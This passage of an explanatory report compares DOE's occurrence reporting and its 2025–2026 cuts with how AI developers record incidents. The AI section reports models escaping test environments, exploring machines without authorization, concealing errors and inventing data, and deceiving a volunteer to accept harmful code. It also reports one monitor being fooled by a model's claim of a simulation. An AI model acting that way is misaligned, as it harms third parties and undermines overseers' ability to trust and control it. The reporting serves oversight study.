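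The 2017 order had no separate grade for recurring problems. It made DOE's program offices responsible for reviewing occurrence data for "potential performance gaps".

### Where reports did lead to changes

The clearest successes happened within a single site, soon after an event. SLAC responded to its lifting near miss in 2004 by revising its procedures, improving its refresher training and introducing special lifting devices. After a series of trips and falls, it inspected the entire floor of the accelerator tunnel for similar hazards.

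In June 2010 an electrician at the Paducah uranium plant in Kentucky felt a tingle after brushing against a metal conduit under an office trailer. Staff found that the conduit was live and cut the power to that side of the trailer. They then tested the conduits on similarly installed trailers and found no others that were live. An occurrence report should prompt this kind of check, but the site did it before filing its report. The check happened because the electrician spoke up and staff followed up, not because of the central database.

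Counterfeit parts would be a better test of whether the database helped other sites. If one site finds a fake bolt or circuit breaker, others can search their stores for the same item and count how many they remove, which would be much easier to verify than a change in how people plan their work. By the mid-2000s DOE had a process for identifying suspect parts that could affect many of its sites.

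The Department of Energy received 32 reports of suspect, counterfeit or defective items from 2022 to 2025, between five and 11 each year. These reports record discoveries, so to show that sites learned from each other, the department would also need to record which sites searched for each item after the first report and what they found. A site that searched and found nothing would have no occurrence to report, even though it had used the information properly.

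### Hazardous energy from 2022 to 2025

Live circuits and similar hazards still produce many reports. The Department of Energy's review of recent fiscal years counts these hazardous energy events:

| Fiscal year | Hazardous energy reports | Share of all reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 171 | 18% |
| 2023 | 191 | 17% |
| 2024 | 225 | 21% |
| 2025 | 204 | 22% |

These numbers cover a broader category than those of 2004 to 2010, one that includes steam, pressurized gas and other sources of energy, and DOE rewrote its criteria between the two periods. The difference therefore doesn't show that electrical safety got worse.

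The comparison is fairer within the four years. Reports rose by 32 percent from 2022 to 2024, which is more than chance would usually produce. The drop in 2025 could easily be due to chance. Sites may have done more work in 2024, but hours worked would have had to rise by 32 percent to explain the whole increase. If hours rose by 10 percent, for example, reports per hour still rose by about 20 percent. Workers may also have become more willing to report.

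The counts show that two decades after the campaign, sites were still finding uncontrolled energy, or failing to control it properly, almost four times a week. They cannot show how many more events there would have been without the reports, lessons and campaigns. To work that out, DOE would need event rates per hour worked for each site, and a record of which precautions each site had adopted and when.

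## Reporting burden and the decision to cut requirements

Nobody has shown how many accidents the reports prevented, so DOE could reasonably ask whether reporting was worth the effort. In August 2025 its Office of Nuclear Energy (NE) cut the list of events that NE contractors had to report. A year later DOE cancelled the general occurrence reporting order as part of a wider revision meant to give scientists more time for research.

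### What a report costs

Reporting burden is the time and money people spend complying with a reporting rule. The relevant part here is the work that would stop if the rule went away. Without the rule, a competent laboratory would still investigate a shock from a frayed cord, but it would not match the event to a numbered criterion, meet DOE's deadlines or answer DOE's reviewers.

DOE does not seem to have published the hours or cost of an occurrence report. The nearest official figure is an estimated 1.8 hours per response for a different form, DOE's *Electric Emergency Incident and Disturbance Report*, which covers emergencies in the electricity supply. An occurrence report with an analysis of causes must take much longer. The table shows the total burden under different assumptions for the roughly 1,000 reports that sites filed each year from 2022 to 2025.

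| Assumed hours per report | Hours per year | Full-time jobs (2,000 hours each) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1,800 | About 1 |
| 20 | 20,000 | 10 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 50 |

Even 50 jobs would be a small number across all of DOE's laboratories and plants. Hanford alone had an estimated 5,500 contractor workers in 2016.

Laboratories also spend time on events they decide not to report. Fermilab's review for 2004 listed 20 incidents, and the laboratory reported two of them. At Jefferson Lab, a nuclear physics laboratory, staff write up "notable events" and a reporting officer determines which ones must be reported to DOE, under the laboratory's *Occurrence Reporting to Department of Energy (DOE) and Notification Procedure*, which was written for an older DOE manual. Berkeley Lab divides the job into six processes, including training, with roles for people from subcontractors to the chief operating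 officer's staff. If sites screened ten events for each one they reported, and each screening took five hours, the work would add 25 jobs. Much of this work would continue without DOE's order, because a laboratory needs to know about its own incidents.

These are guesses, but they suggest that occurrence reporting took up tens of jobs, or perhaps a few hundred. The burden argument is stronger for DOE's rules as a whole. The Department of Energy's *DOE Directives/List B* for Berkeley Lab, from about August 2025, lists more than 50 directives, on subjects from bridges to official travel, in addition to federal regulations.

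### The Office of Nuclear Energy's shorter list

The Office of Nuclear Energy (NE) has its own order, NE O 232.2, which replaces DOE O 232.2A at the facilities NE is responsible for. It lists 27 reporting criteria in seven groups, compared with 70 in ten groups in the general order. NE left out the groups for nuclear explosives, for notices from outside regulators, and for management concerns and near misses. Dropping the nuclear explosives group made little difference, since the weapons program belongs to another part of DOE.

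Within the groups it kept, NE also raised the bar. Three subjects show how:

| Subject | DOE O 232.2A (2017) | NE O 232.2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Live circuits and other hazardous energy | High report if a worker touched the source; Low report if somebody discovered an uncontrolled source | Report only if a worker touches the source |
| Accidental nuclear chain reaction | High report once so many documented controls had failed that losing one more could allow the accident | Report only if the accident happens |
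| Worker's exposure to a chemical | Low report above the safety limit; High report above 10 times the limit or at an immediately dangerous level | Report only above 10 times the limit or at an immediately dangerous level |

In the first two rows, NE still requires reports of accidents but no longer requires reports of the warnings that might come before them. A shock from a frayed cord is still reportable, but a bare wire that an operator notices in time is not. However, the failure of a control against a chain reaction is still reportable as a degraded system if the control is also one of the facility's designated safety systems. A steel column that falls and misses everyone is also reportable if a senior manager formally stops the work because of it.

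NE's rules are in some ways stricter for the events that must still be reported. They have no report levels, so every occurrence has the same deadlines: two hours to categorize it, four more to tell the Facility Representative, and two business days for a written report. Every final report must include any causes and corrective actions that the contractor has identified. Under the general order, a Low report, such as one on a counterfeit part, could take ten business days and omit the causes. NE gets fewer reports, but a larger share of them should explain what went wrong.

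NE does not seem to have checked its shorter order very carefully. The deadline for the final report is 90 days in the order's table and 60 days in its text. A note on transportation refers to Group 8, which no longer exists, and an exception for late equipment tests points to a separate criterion that is missing. The errors are small, but contractors will have to ask DOE what it meant, as they did with an earlier order.

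NE's order also leaves it unclear where the reports go. It has contractors send them to the local DOE manager and mentions an "Issues Management database", but it does not define that database or mention ORPS by name. The local manager must tell NE about information with wider implications for DOE, but only has to "consider whether" reports from other organizations reach the people who could use them.

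In the same month, NE approved a separate order, the Department of Energy's *Accident Investigations* (2025), which calls learning from "accidents and near misses" an essential component of organizational learning. But NE cannot learn from near misses it never hears about, and its investigation boards are for serious accidents such as deaths. Contractors can still study near misses locally, so it is mainly other sites that lose the chance to learn from them.

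DOE's figures for 2022 to 2025 allow a rough estimate of the share of reports that would still be required if the whole department used NE's list. Of the 4,027 reports, 369 were at the High level and about 740 concerned degraded safety systems, a category NE kept. Together these make up about 1,100 reports, or a little over a quarter. The true share would differ somewhat, because NE dropped some High criteria and kept several other Low ones.

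### The revision of August 2026

On 13 August 2026 DOE announced new versions of many of its directives, most of which the deputy secretary had approved on 5 August. DOE called the effort Project Velocity and later the Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative. Berkeley Lab (2026) described the release as Phase I, so more changes may follow.

Published counts of the changes differ. Berkeley Lab wrote that DOE had revised or cancelled approximately 58 directives, 34 of them in its own contract. ExchangeMonitor's *Rebranded DOE initiative meant to review operation at national labs* (2026) repeats the figure of 58 from Berkeley Lab's notice. Members of Congress Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray counted 50, with 46 revised and four cancelled. Mergers may explain part of the gap, since DOE combined six security orders into one. If Kaptur and Murray counted the new order once and Berkeley Lab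 counted all six old ones, that would account for five of the roughly eight directives separating the two counts.

#### Whether DOE cancelled the occurrence reporting order

It did, according to DOE's own contract paperwork. In Fermilab's *Amendment of Solicitation/Modification of Contract*, effective 18 August, DOE removed four orders from the laboratory's list and gave the reason for each as "Cancelled Directive". Four is also the number of cancellations that Kaptur and Murray counted. No replacement appears beside any of them, although other rules cover part of the same ground:

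| Removed order | What it was for | What Fermilab's operator still has |
|---|---|---|
| DOE O 232.2A | Occurrence reporting | Orders on emergencies and on accident investigations |
| DOE O 231.1B | Environment, safety and health reporting, including injuries | The federal worker safety regulation |
| DOE O 442.2 | Differing professional opinions, a formal way to dispute a technical safety judgment | The order on employee concerns |
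| DOE O 252.1A | DOE's technical standards program | No obvious substitute |

The emergency order is a poor substitute for occurrence reporting. The Department of Energy's *Comprehensive Emergency Management System* (2026) sets out who decides what in an emergency, but emergencies were only one of the 70 reporting criteria.

DOE also issued *Conduct of Operations* (2026) for nuclear facilities. The order requires operators to tell their supervisors promptly about anything abnormal and to keep logs, which supervisors check for trends. It also requires DOE to keep assigning Facility Representatives, so somebody on site should still hear about a problem. But the order does not list events to report to headquarters, and it is not in the contract of a particle physics laboratory such as Fermilab.

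Injury records have a firmer basis in regulation. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Recordkeeping and reporting* section on worker safety, contractors must follow the applicable standards for recording injuries and must not conceal information about violations. But they must also report injuries "consistent with DOE reporting directives", and DOE has now cancelled the main one. A contractor could therefore keep complete injury records and still have no clear instruction on what to send to DOE. The regulation itself may also change, since the Department of Energy's *Worker Safety and Health Requirements To Support Reform of Nuclear Reactor Testing* (2026) proposes amending part of it to speed up the approval of advanced reactors.

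Other reports also relied on the cancelled orders. In May 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) was still telling sites how to write the annual environmental reports that DOE O 231.1B required.

#### Whether ORPS still takes reports

DOE does not seem to have announced that ORPS has closed, and there are reasons to think it is still open. In January 2026, DOE called it "a foundational Department of Energy (DOE) tool". In its August order on operating experience, DOE still expects headquarters to draw on occurrence reports. Contractors whose contracts still include the old order must also keep filing these reports. The system could therefore stay open while a growing number of sites are not required to use it.

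How quickly a laboratory's requirements change depends on its contract. Fermilab's operator and DOE changed their contract through a supplemental agreement. At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington State, DOE replaced the contract's whole list of directives through a unilateral modification, after notifying the contractor by e-mail on 13 August (Department of Energy, 2026). Berkeley Lab's contract included all four of the cancelled orders in 2025, and the lab wrote after the announcement that it would spend the coming weeks and months updating its policies and training to match.

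NE's contractors got the lighter rules in 2025 but may now have more to report than Fermilab's. The order covering NE's contractors is separate, and there is no sign that DOE has cancelled it.

### The case for cutting

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) argues that "outdated and duplicative" requirements take up time that scientists and engineers should spend on their missions. Energy Secretary Chris Wright described the changes as "removing unnecessary barriers". DOE gave no estimate of the hours or money it expected to save.

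DOE also wrote that the reforms build on more than three decades of recommendations from Congress, GAO, the National Academies and others, who had found its directives unnecessarily complex. It did not name the reviews, so it is hard to check whether any of them recommended dropping occurrence reports. Some of GAO's work suggests the opposite, including its 1989 recommendation that DOE make its reporting rules more specific. DOE's directives could well be too complex overall even if this order is necessary.

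#### Were the requirements duplicates?

Some reporting requirements overlapped. A contractor that declared an emergency had to follow the emergency order and also file an occurrence report, and some transport accidents were reported to both DOE and the Department of Transportation. DOE had tried to prevent this kind of overlap. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, an archived page from about 2012, requirements in orders had to be unique to DOE.

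However, duplication does not seem to have been the main problem, because NE kept several duplicate requirements and cut much of what was unique. Its transportation group still includes incidents that require immediate notice under federal transport rules, and packaging defects that already require a written report to a regulator or to DOE's certifying official. The near misses and management concerns it dropped generally did not have to be reported to anyone else.

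#### Did trivial reports hide serious ones?

A common objection to broad reporting rules is that readers who get hundreds of reports about minor events may pay less attention to the important ones. Nine in ten reports were below the High level, which gives this objection some support, though DOE did not raise it in its announcement.

The volume was low, though. A thousand reports a year is about four per working day for the whole department, and fewer than two a week were graded High. DOE graded the reports so that readers could start with the most serious. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board complained in 1990 that high-priority reports were being neglected, but a shorter list of reporting criteria does not guarantee that serious reports get attention. A shorter list would not have helped SLAC, which was too slow to act on its own findings in 2004.

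#### Can laboratories judge their own risks?

Laboratories know their own hazards better than headquarters does. Berkeley Lab, for example, added a reporting criterion for firefighting foam that was not on DOE's list. An accelerator laboratory and a plutonium plant should not need identical safety programs.

There are reasons not to let each laboratory decide for itself what to report to DOE. DOE's independent reviewers found that sites had wrongly classed many injuries as unrelated to work, though some of those sites were already under suspicion. A laboratory also cannot tell from its own records that three other sites have found the same type of faulty breaker. *Departmental Directives Program* (DOE, 2024) lists consistency across sites as one of the purposes of directives.

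Kaptur and Murray describe DOE's stated aim as a shift from "procedural compliance to performance-based accountability". DOE would judge contractors by their results instead of checking how they work. That can be a good way to manage expert organizations, but it requires comparable information about results. The two reporting orders DOE cancelled were among its main ways of getting that information. Cutting rules on how to do the work would have fitted the aim much better than cutting rules on reporting what went wrong.

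### The objections

Kaptur and Murray are the senior Democrats on the House and Senate subcommittees that fund DOE. In their letter of 20 November, which the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published, they asked the acting inspector general, Sarah Nelson, to evaluate the revision. They are concerned that it weakens safety protections and removes both standardized reporting and formal ways of resolving disputes. They also complain that DOE has not explained how it chose which orders to change.

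Most of the letter consists of questions, in four groups:

- Who took part in the changes, and did contractors propose or draft any of the language?
- What safety assessments or other evidence did DOE rely on, and was saving money the main reason?
- How far do the changes reduce DOE's ability to oversee its contractors?
- Will DOE be slower to notice cost overruns, delays and worker exposures, and could the loss of common data cost taxpayers more in the long run?

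In August, DOE had promised to preserve "strong oversight, accountability, and operational excellence" and strong protections for workers, the public and the environment. Berkeley Lab told its staff that modernization did not mean weakening DOE's commitment to standards. These are statements of intent, and DOE did not explain how headquarters would find out about events that contractors no longer had to report.

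Kaptur and Murray asked the inspector general for a briefing within 30 days, or by 20 December. As of early December, neither the inspector general nor DOE seems to have published a reply.

The charge that DOE eliminated standardized occurrence reporting is largely right. Fermilab's operator is no longer required to do it, and DOE no longer has a general order to put into new contracts. But the requirement has not yet ended everywhere, because the Office of Nuclear Energy has its own order and some contractors may still have the old one in their contracts.

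The objection about disputes is only partly right. Employees can still use the employee concerns program, and a federal regulation still protects contractor employees from retaliation. But they have lost the procedure designed for engineers who think a technical safety decision is wrong, as opposed to employees with complaints about their treatment at work.

It is fair to investigate contractor influence, but that influence is not new. DOE acknowledges that it worked with laboratory leaders on the revision, as it had worked with contractors on the earlier reporting orders. The inspector general could usefully establish whether workers, unions and independent safety experts had a comparable say in the revision.

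The weakest premise is that workers will be less safe without the reports. It is plausible, and DOE's own claim that reporting made operations safer supports it. But nobody has shown that the reports reduced accidents, so nobody can estimate how many more accidents there will be without them. DOE likewise has not shown that the reports were useless or that dropping them will save much time. The underlying disagreement is about who should have to produce the evidence. It seems reasonable to expect it from those who want to remove the rule, given that the rule covered sites with plutonium and its burden amounted to perhaps tens of jobs.

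DOE also had less drastic options. In February 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) eased some reporting requirements for commercial reactors by deciding not to cite certain violations of its rule on reporting non-emergency events (*Enforcement Manual Change Notice*, 2026). The rule stayed in place, so NRC can start enforcing it again without writing a new one. DOE could have kept only the High reports and the near misses. Sites filed about 160 of these a year from 2022 to 2025, so this would have cut the number of reports by more than four fifths.

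### Data that would show harm or benefit

To show a benefit, DOE would need to know how many hours each laboratory spent on occurrence reporting before the change and how many it spends now. If the reporting staff move to an internal system that does the same job, the savings will be small. Research output would be a poor measure because funding and staffing affect it far more than a few reporting jobs do.

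Any harm from the change will be difficult to detect, partly because the change also affects the measurements. NE's new criteria took effect at the end of fiscal year 2025, and other sites began to drop out near the end of fiscal year 2026. The number of ORPS reports will probably fall regardless of whether the laboratories become safer.

Researchers would have to use records that do not depend on the cancelled order, such as deaths, hospital stays, workers' compensation claims and measured radiation doses, all adjusted for hours worked. The staggered timing could help them, since NE's sites changed first, Fermilab changed a year later, and others will follow as their contracts change. If serious injuries rose at each group of sites soon after its change, but not at the other sites, that would be fairly good evidence of harm.

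DOE would need several years of High reports to detect a 20 percent rise in serious events. Sites filed about 92 of these reports a year from 2022 to 2025. A 20 percent rise would bring that to about 111, but two successive years can easily differ by that much by chance. Four-year totals would be about 369 before the rise and 443 after it, a difference that chance would seldom produce. The comparison would be valid only if every site kept counting serious events in the same way. At 100 hours per report, 92 reports a year would require fewer than five full-time staff.

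## How AI developers record and report incidents

In August and September 2026, while DOE was cancelling its reporting order, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, were adding rules for incidents involving their own models. Earlier that summer, models at both companies had got beyond tests meant to contain them.

### What counts as an internal AI incident

AI developers have no standard definition of an internal incident. A workable one is an event during the training, testing or internal use of a model in which the model acts outside the limits its operators intended, or a safeguard on it fails, whether or not anybody comes to harm. Four related ideas are easy to confuse with it:

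| Term | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Public harm | Somebody outside the company suffers, usually through a released product | A customer loses money by following a chatbot's advice |
| Security breach | An intruder gets into a computer system or steals from it | A thief copies a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves |
| Failed evaluation | A model shows bad behavior in a test built to look for it, and the test stays contained | A model cheats on a coding exercise that testers designed to tempt it |
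| Ordinary error | A model gets something wrong while doing what it was supposed to do | A model misquotes a court decision |

The categories overlap. When a model breaks into another company's computers, the event is an internal incident for the model's developer and a security breach for the other company.

A failed evaluation can mean that the safety process worked. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that OpenAI had held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behavior. If the same persistence led a model to access a system it was not supposed to, that would be an incident.

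In September, OpenAI disclosed six cases of models concealing mistakes and making up data, according to *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026). An invented figure may be an ordinary error, but concealing an error is more serious because it weakens a safeguard. People who supervise a model rely on its account of what it did.

In a post on models that work for long periods, OpenAI described an incident it judged low-severity. A model noticed that a computing resource was missing and began exploring its user's other machines. It also tried and failed to get into machines belonging to other employees. It had no good reason to do any of this. When OpenAI replayed the situation, its new monitoring system missed the behavior. Cases like this are probably the closest AI equivalent of the near misses that DOE collected.

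### What OpenAI and Anthropic do inside the company

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy regulators in California and the European Union, describes the company's general procedure for handling incidents. The company keeps an internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Once somebody raises a possible incident, staff decide whether it qualifies, grade its severity and notify the appropriate teams. Response teams contain the problem and look for its root cause, scope and impact. OpenAI then checks whether the law requires it to tell anyone, and may write a retrospective "if needed".

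OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a stricter rule for the most urgent cases. Software monitors models as they work and passes suspicious activity to more powerful automated investigators. If they find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

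Anthropic set out its own changes in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Where can an alert come from? | Monitoring software, employees, users, regulators or the press | Monitoring software and searches of past transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did |
| What triggers an urgent response? | A likely violation of a critical security boundary | An aggressive attempt to probe or escape a test environment, or unexpected internet access |
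| What happens at once? | Three teams are paged and must pause the activity or show a false alarm | Software blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human |
| Who investigates? | Internal response teams | Internal staff, plus an outside evaluator for the incidents of summer 2026 |
| Who hears about it? | Authorities where the law requires it, and others where OpenAI thinks it advisable | Affected parties, in the cases Anthropic has published |
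| What does the company publish? | Reports under a voluntary framework, since September 2026 | Reports on individual cases, with a regular process in preparation |

OpenAI's framework has no severity scale, no internal deadlines and no named official who decides whether an event qualifies, so an outsider cannot check the procedure. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does name decision makers, but only for safeguards on powerful models. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the leaders.

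Human judgment can also make automated monitoring less effective. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings about faulty training environments as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. A DOE contractor made a similar judgment whenever it decided an event fell below the reporting threshold.

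Outside testers are another weak point. Anthropic now asks organizations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to monitor each run in real time, alert a human and end the exercise if the model goes out of bounds. Its published practices don't include a deadline for reporting such an incident to Anthropic. In August, Meta disclosed that a model in development had hacked a third party's system after an outside testing company's mistake gave it internet access, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

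#### Incidents that surfaced late

Anthropic learned of its worst incidents by reviewing old records. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment, which prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 transcripts for similar cases. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests.

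The search had missed some transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found them in August while gathering records that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had asked to see. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A simple check for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, or 2 percent, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is fairly reassuring, but the review relied on a model. Anthropic also found that one kind of monitor would have missed the most serious of the four, because the model in that incident had written that it was in a simulation and the monitor accepted this as true.

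Anthropic also had to correct its first report. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had said they thought the targets were simulated. After six more weeks of work, it concluded that the models had disregarded strong evidence that the targets were real. A quick report is useful for warning others, but its account of the causes may need to be corrected later.

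Outsiders forced another disclosure. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents were responsible and that it had not publicly disclosed the incident, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks.

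On 16 September, OpenAI published the promised framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers how the company tracks, investigates and discloses cases. It came with six reports on behavior from the previous six months. According to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, the company was also introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally. Readers cannot tell from six reports how common such behavior is without also knowing how many cases OpenAI tracked but did not publish.

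### The UK test of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has given an unusually full account of how it handled an incident. From 25 to 28 July it was testing whether models could solve a security puzzle on a simulated network. It had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do.

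On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team running the test began reviewing the activity within minutes and found that a model had proposed malicious code to a real software project. AISI declared a security incident, stopped all related tests and cut off internal access to its most capable models. Every run had ended within an hour of the alert.

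The one-hour response was fast, but the unsanctioned behavior had started up to three days earlier. AISI's *Incident Report* acknowledges that general security monitoring caught it after the fact, because nobody was watching the test with purpose-built tools.

AISI then reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 used false identities to press a volunteer to accept the harmful code. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar cases when iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

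Before publishing, AISI notified GitHub, the website that hosted the software project, and worked with it to alert the users involved. It also contacted other affected parties. AISI published its report on 4 August, a week after the alert. The report does not give the date AISI told Anthropic or OpenAI. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded publicly the day AISI published, saying the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about testing AI agents safely.

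A reporting rule limited to escapes or broken instructions would have missed this incident, because no model escaped from its test environment and nobody had told the models to leave outsiders alone. The word "intended" in the definition above covers it, because AISI had given the models internet access so that they could download tools.

Analyzing the causes took much longer. AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations on 23 October, 87 days after the alert. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined the nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs in which the model had taken unsanctioned actions. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

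AISI's researchers replayed the situation in simulations and reported the results in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

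Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat a model's bad behavior as important evidence even if the model wrote that the situation wasn't real. Otherwise, a developer could dismiss many incidents because of what the model wrote.

Besides publishing, AISI promised in August to introduce real-time monitoring, check that every task can be solved as intended, and allow internet access only where staff can justify it. By October, it had reported extensive work on security, containment and monitoring (AISI, 2026), and Anthropic had confirmed that open internet access was no longer standard in AISI's tests of hacking ability.

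### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

On 20 September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause lasted until 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November.

The pause was OpenAI's second in two months. In August the company had announced a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models. By then it had also begun isolating risky work from the internet and had adopted the 30-minute rule. OpenAI wrote in August that it was still moving a significant number of projects to the new security standard, so the September incident happened while these corrections were under way.

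The pause was public by 28 September. Beaumont reported that OpenAI would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and linked the decision to disclosures that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorization. The report doesn't cover how staff discovered the research model's internet access, who ordered the pause or which outsiders OpenAI notified. If the August rule worked as written, the three teams would have received an alert and could stop the activity themselves. Halting all frontier training was a much larger step and presumably required a decision by the company's leaders.

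On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI issued early guidelines on the evidence that should be required before frontier training continues. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* includes a section on investigating incidents. Three weeks after training resumed, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described a new offline training environment and what happened when OpenAI had its own models attack it. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were meant to be isolated. Publishing weaknesses found through deliberate testing is close to publishing near misses, and it lets other developers check for the same flaws.

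By November, OpenAI's frontier training ran without live internet access, and a central system could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Both corrective actions are specific enough for an outside assessor to test.

### Protection for staff who report

Monitoring software will not detect that a manager has played down an incident, so developers also need employees to speak up. In its policy on raising concerns, OpenAI asks staff to report AI safety concerns that discussion has not resolved. It also asks employees who disagree with a decision to consider whether the decision was well intended, soundly reasoned and properly debated, since "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". That is reasonable for ordinary technical disputes, but a nervous employee could read it as a reason to stay quiet.

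AIWI, an organization that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, reviewed OpenAI's policy on raising concerns. OpenAI promises to acknowledge a concern within two business days and give an update within 30 days. It also promises to check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing a case, which is useful because someone who has already reported a concern may not want to report retaliation as well. AIWI could not tell whether the experts who review safety concerns work for OpenAI or come from outside.

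SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, bars developers from punishing covered employees for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

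The law covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who saw a model misbehave might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected illegal conduct, but it might not help, since much of what happened in 2026 was probably legal for the developers. The European Union's AI Act extends existing whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act.

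Staff can also tell outside assessors what they know about incidents. Under Anthropic's September agreement with METR, employees could share confidential information with METR's investigators, who could also read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks, and both sides could agree to extend it. An assessor with this access can compare what staff recall with what the company published.

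### What the law requires

California's SB 53 and the EU's rules already require developers to report certain incidents to a government. New York's RAISE Act, which also requires such reports, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | European Union: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the European Commission from 2 August 2026 |
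| What must be reported | A "critical safety incident" | Critical safety incidents, on a model close to California's | A "serious incident" |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days for a first report in the code |
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | The state, with a new office in its Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

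SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- somebody gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe

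The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Only the last item on the list does not require actual harm.

The EU definition of a serious incident also depends on harm: death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. The code of practice, which developers sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act, requires a first report within two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for a death and 15 for the other harms. Signatories must then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

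#### Events inside the company before release

California's law covers more of a developer's internal work than the other laws do. It applies once a developer has begun training a sufficiently large model, and an event can count as an incident even if the model has not been released. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The state could learn from these summaries that a developer sees a danger, but the summaries need not list the incidents behind it.

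The EU rules are less clear. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. It is harder to tell whether this exclusion applies when a model already on sale causes a problem during an internal test, or when a new model is trained alongside one on sale.

OpenAI's framework has a similar gap. Its main risk process covers released models and, "in some cases", models used internally, where they might get around oversight. The separate incident response plan is broader.

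On the published facts, neither of the two 2026 cases seems clearly reportable. The UK test injured nobody, and Mythos 5 deceived outsiders rather than its developer, so California's fourth category does not fit well. OpenAI's research model would have met that category only if it had deceived OpenAI to reach the internet and had shown a much greater risk of catastrophe. The Next Web similarly wrote that the wiki fitted neither the security breaches nor the serious harms in the EU code. The four incidents at Anthropic come closer to the EU's category for cybersecurity breaches, because models got into other organizations' systems.

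Most of what the public knows about these events therefore comes from voluntary disclosure. Keeping either case secret might not have broken any reporting law.

#### Federal override

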